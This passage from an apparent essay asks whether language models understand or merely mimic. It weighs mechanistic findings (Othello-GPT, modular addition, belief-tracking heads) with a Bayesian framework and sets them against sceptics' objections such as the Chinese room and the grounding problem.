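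Two other papers looked for similar mechanisms. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) finds that models keep beliefs and reality in a shared store and separate them by how they route information. In *Mechanist* (2026), an AI research system identified "belief heads" in the small models Pythia and OLMo and tracked how they formed during training. Before accepting that name, researchers should check whether the same heads also matter for photographs and code.

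### When a mechanism counts against mimicry

Many philosophers think that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from this idea in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* and distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism.

The lowest level is conceptual understanding, which connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and only that bridge produces its strongest responses. When researchers set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text claiming that it was the bridge.

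The next level is an understanding of the state of the world, which connects facts and keeps them up to date. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves without ever seeing a board or the rules. Researchers kept a quarter of the possible games out of its training data, and it still predicted legal moves in them. Probes could read from its activity whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc, or held the opponent's. When the researchers changed the model's representation of a disc, it predicted moves that were legal only on the changed board. Memorized sequences of moves would not explain this result, because a model that relied on them would have no representation of the board to change.

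The highest level is principled understanding, where one rule replaces many separate facts. Here the example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12. For instance, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. At first the network memorized the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. It had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. In outline, it gives each possible answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$ the score

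$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where each $k$ is a different speed of going around the circle. The right answer scores 1 at every speed. With $k = 1$, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. With $k = 20$, it scores only 0.44, but now 30 scores 0.998. Adding the two speeds gives 2.00 for 13, 1.44 for 12 and 1.58 for 30, so the right answer clearly wins. The real network used five speeds.

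This is strong evidence against memorization, because the same calculation works for sums the network never saw. Beckmann and Queloz consider it a form of explanatory understanding. But it isn't understanding in the sense used here, which also requires handling new forms and uses. For example, the network can't work out what time it will be in nine hours, because it takes only pairs of numbers as input.

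The case against mimicry in these examples depends on how the networks reach their answers, and it would be just as strong if the parts involved also had other functions. A damage study that showed only which part the networks needed would not have revealed the board or the circle.

A model may also have a good mechanism and fail to use it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" in which rules, memorized facts and shortcuts work in parallel. In one case, researchers found a circuit that handled the logic of an argument correctly, but it could be overridden by other mechanisms that responded to how plausible the statements were. Finding a belief-tracking mechanism therefore shows that a model can track beliefs, but for any particular answer it may have used a shortcut instead.

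### Combining behaviour and mechanism

The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that test results and findings about mechanisms should both affect how likely we think it is that a system is intelligent. The same approach works for a narrower question. Let $U$ mean that a model tracks what characters know in a way that carries over to new cases, and let $S$ mean that it relies on shortcuts. If $B$ is its behaviour and $M$ is a finding about its mechanism, Bayes' rule gives

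$$\frac{P(U \mid B, M)}{P(S \mid B, M)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(B \mid U)}{P(B \mid S)} \times \frac{P(M \mid B, U)}{P(M \mid B, S)}.$$

Each of the last two fractions measures how much more likely a finding is if the model tracks knowledge than if it uses shortcuts. The table uses invented numbers and starts from a 20% chance of $U$.

| Finding | Probability if $U$ | Probability if $S$ | Ratio | Chance of $U$ afterwards |
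|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes standard false-belief stories | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Passes altered stories, including true beliefs | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 60% |
| Changing its record of who saw what changes the answer as predicted | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 91% |

Passing the standard stories is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that uses shortcuts would probably pass them too. The altered stories provide better evidence, and the internal change provides the strongest.

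Suppose the last finding were instead that damaging one part of the model harms its answers to false-belief questions and spares everything else. That part might hold a table of stories or a real record of what characters know. If this finding has a probability of 0.3 whether or not the model understands, the ratio is 1 and the chance of $U$ stays at 60%, so finding the module would not be evidence for or against understanding.

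The numbers in each row must be estimated given the results in the earlier rows. For example, a second laboratory might test the same model on altered stories written from the same templates. If the model passed the first time, it will almost certainly pass again, whether it tracks knowledge or uses a shortcut that works on those templates. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and multiplying by 4 again would wrongly raise the chance from 60% to 86%.

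Evidence about mechanisms can also overlap with evidence from tests. A model that passes the altered stories by shortcuts must have fairly sophisticated ones, and these might include a crude list of who was in the room. Changing that list could easily have the predicted effect. If the probability of the last finding under $S$ is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the ratio falls from 7 to 1.75, and the chance of $U$ is 72% instead of 91%. This overlap is a concern for studies that examine only questions the model got right, as Prakash and colleagues did.

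At one point Gilestro includes the mechanism in the formula's starting estimate, and at another he combines it with behaviour as new evidence. Either method works, but using both would count the same finding twice.

### The sceptics' reply

Some sceptics accept all these findings and still deny that the models understand anything. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers are fluent, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning. A common reply is that the whole system might understand even though the person doesn't, just as a brain understands language even though no single neuron does.

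Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. They imagined an intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. The octopus can manage small talk, but when one islander asks for help against a bear, it doesn't know what the words refer to. On this view, a model's record that "Carla knows about the coffee" is only a relation among symbols, because nothing connects "Carla" or "coffee" to the world. This missing connection is called the grounding problem.

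Van Duijn and colleagues describe several replies. Words such as "justice" and "prime number" may get their meaning mostly from their relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. People can refer to things they have never perceived, such as the Andromeda galaxy, because other people used the word before them, and a model's words may refer to things for the same reason. Text can also carry a surprising amount of the world's structure. Given a few examples of direction words in a grid described in text, GPT-3 could use other direction words correctly. It could still do so when researchers rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled the meanings of the words.

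About half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Many models now also process images, and some act as agents. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets some feedback from outside language about what "delete" means.

Gilestro asks sceptics to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The test must be possible to run and must apply equally to people and animals. A sceptic who objects that models lack grounding could meet these conditions by predicting that a model trained only on text will fail at certain new uses of a concept, while a similar model that also sees and acts will succeed. If both models succeeded, grounding would matter less than the sceptic thought. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether acting in the world changes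 a model's representations in this way.

The objection is harder to test if the sceptic means that understanding requires conscious experience. There is no agreed way to measure whether a language model has experiences, and someone who holds this view can accept every finding about belief tracking without changing their verdict. Gilestro argues that a missing ingredient explains nothing if it would make no difference to behaviour or mechanism. That is a good reply to someone who says "real" intelligence is missing but can't say what it would do, but it is much weaker against someone who means experience, because people know from their own case that experience exists. Gilestro's argument is about intelligence and leaves consciousness open.

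A third kind of sceptic doubts that a model's representations of beliefs guide anything except its answers to test questions. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest an experiment to test this, which they believe nobody has done. In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate by giving hints, and each can see everyone's cards except their own. Researchers could change a model's representation of what its partner knows during a game, without asking it about beliefs. If the model then gave the hint that a partner with that knowledge would need, this sceptic should accept that the representation guides more than test answers. If its hints stayed the same, people who had taken its answers about Maxi as a sign of broader understanding should be less confident in that conclusion.
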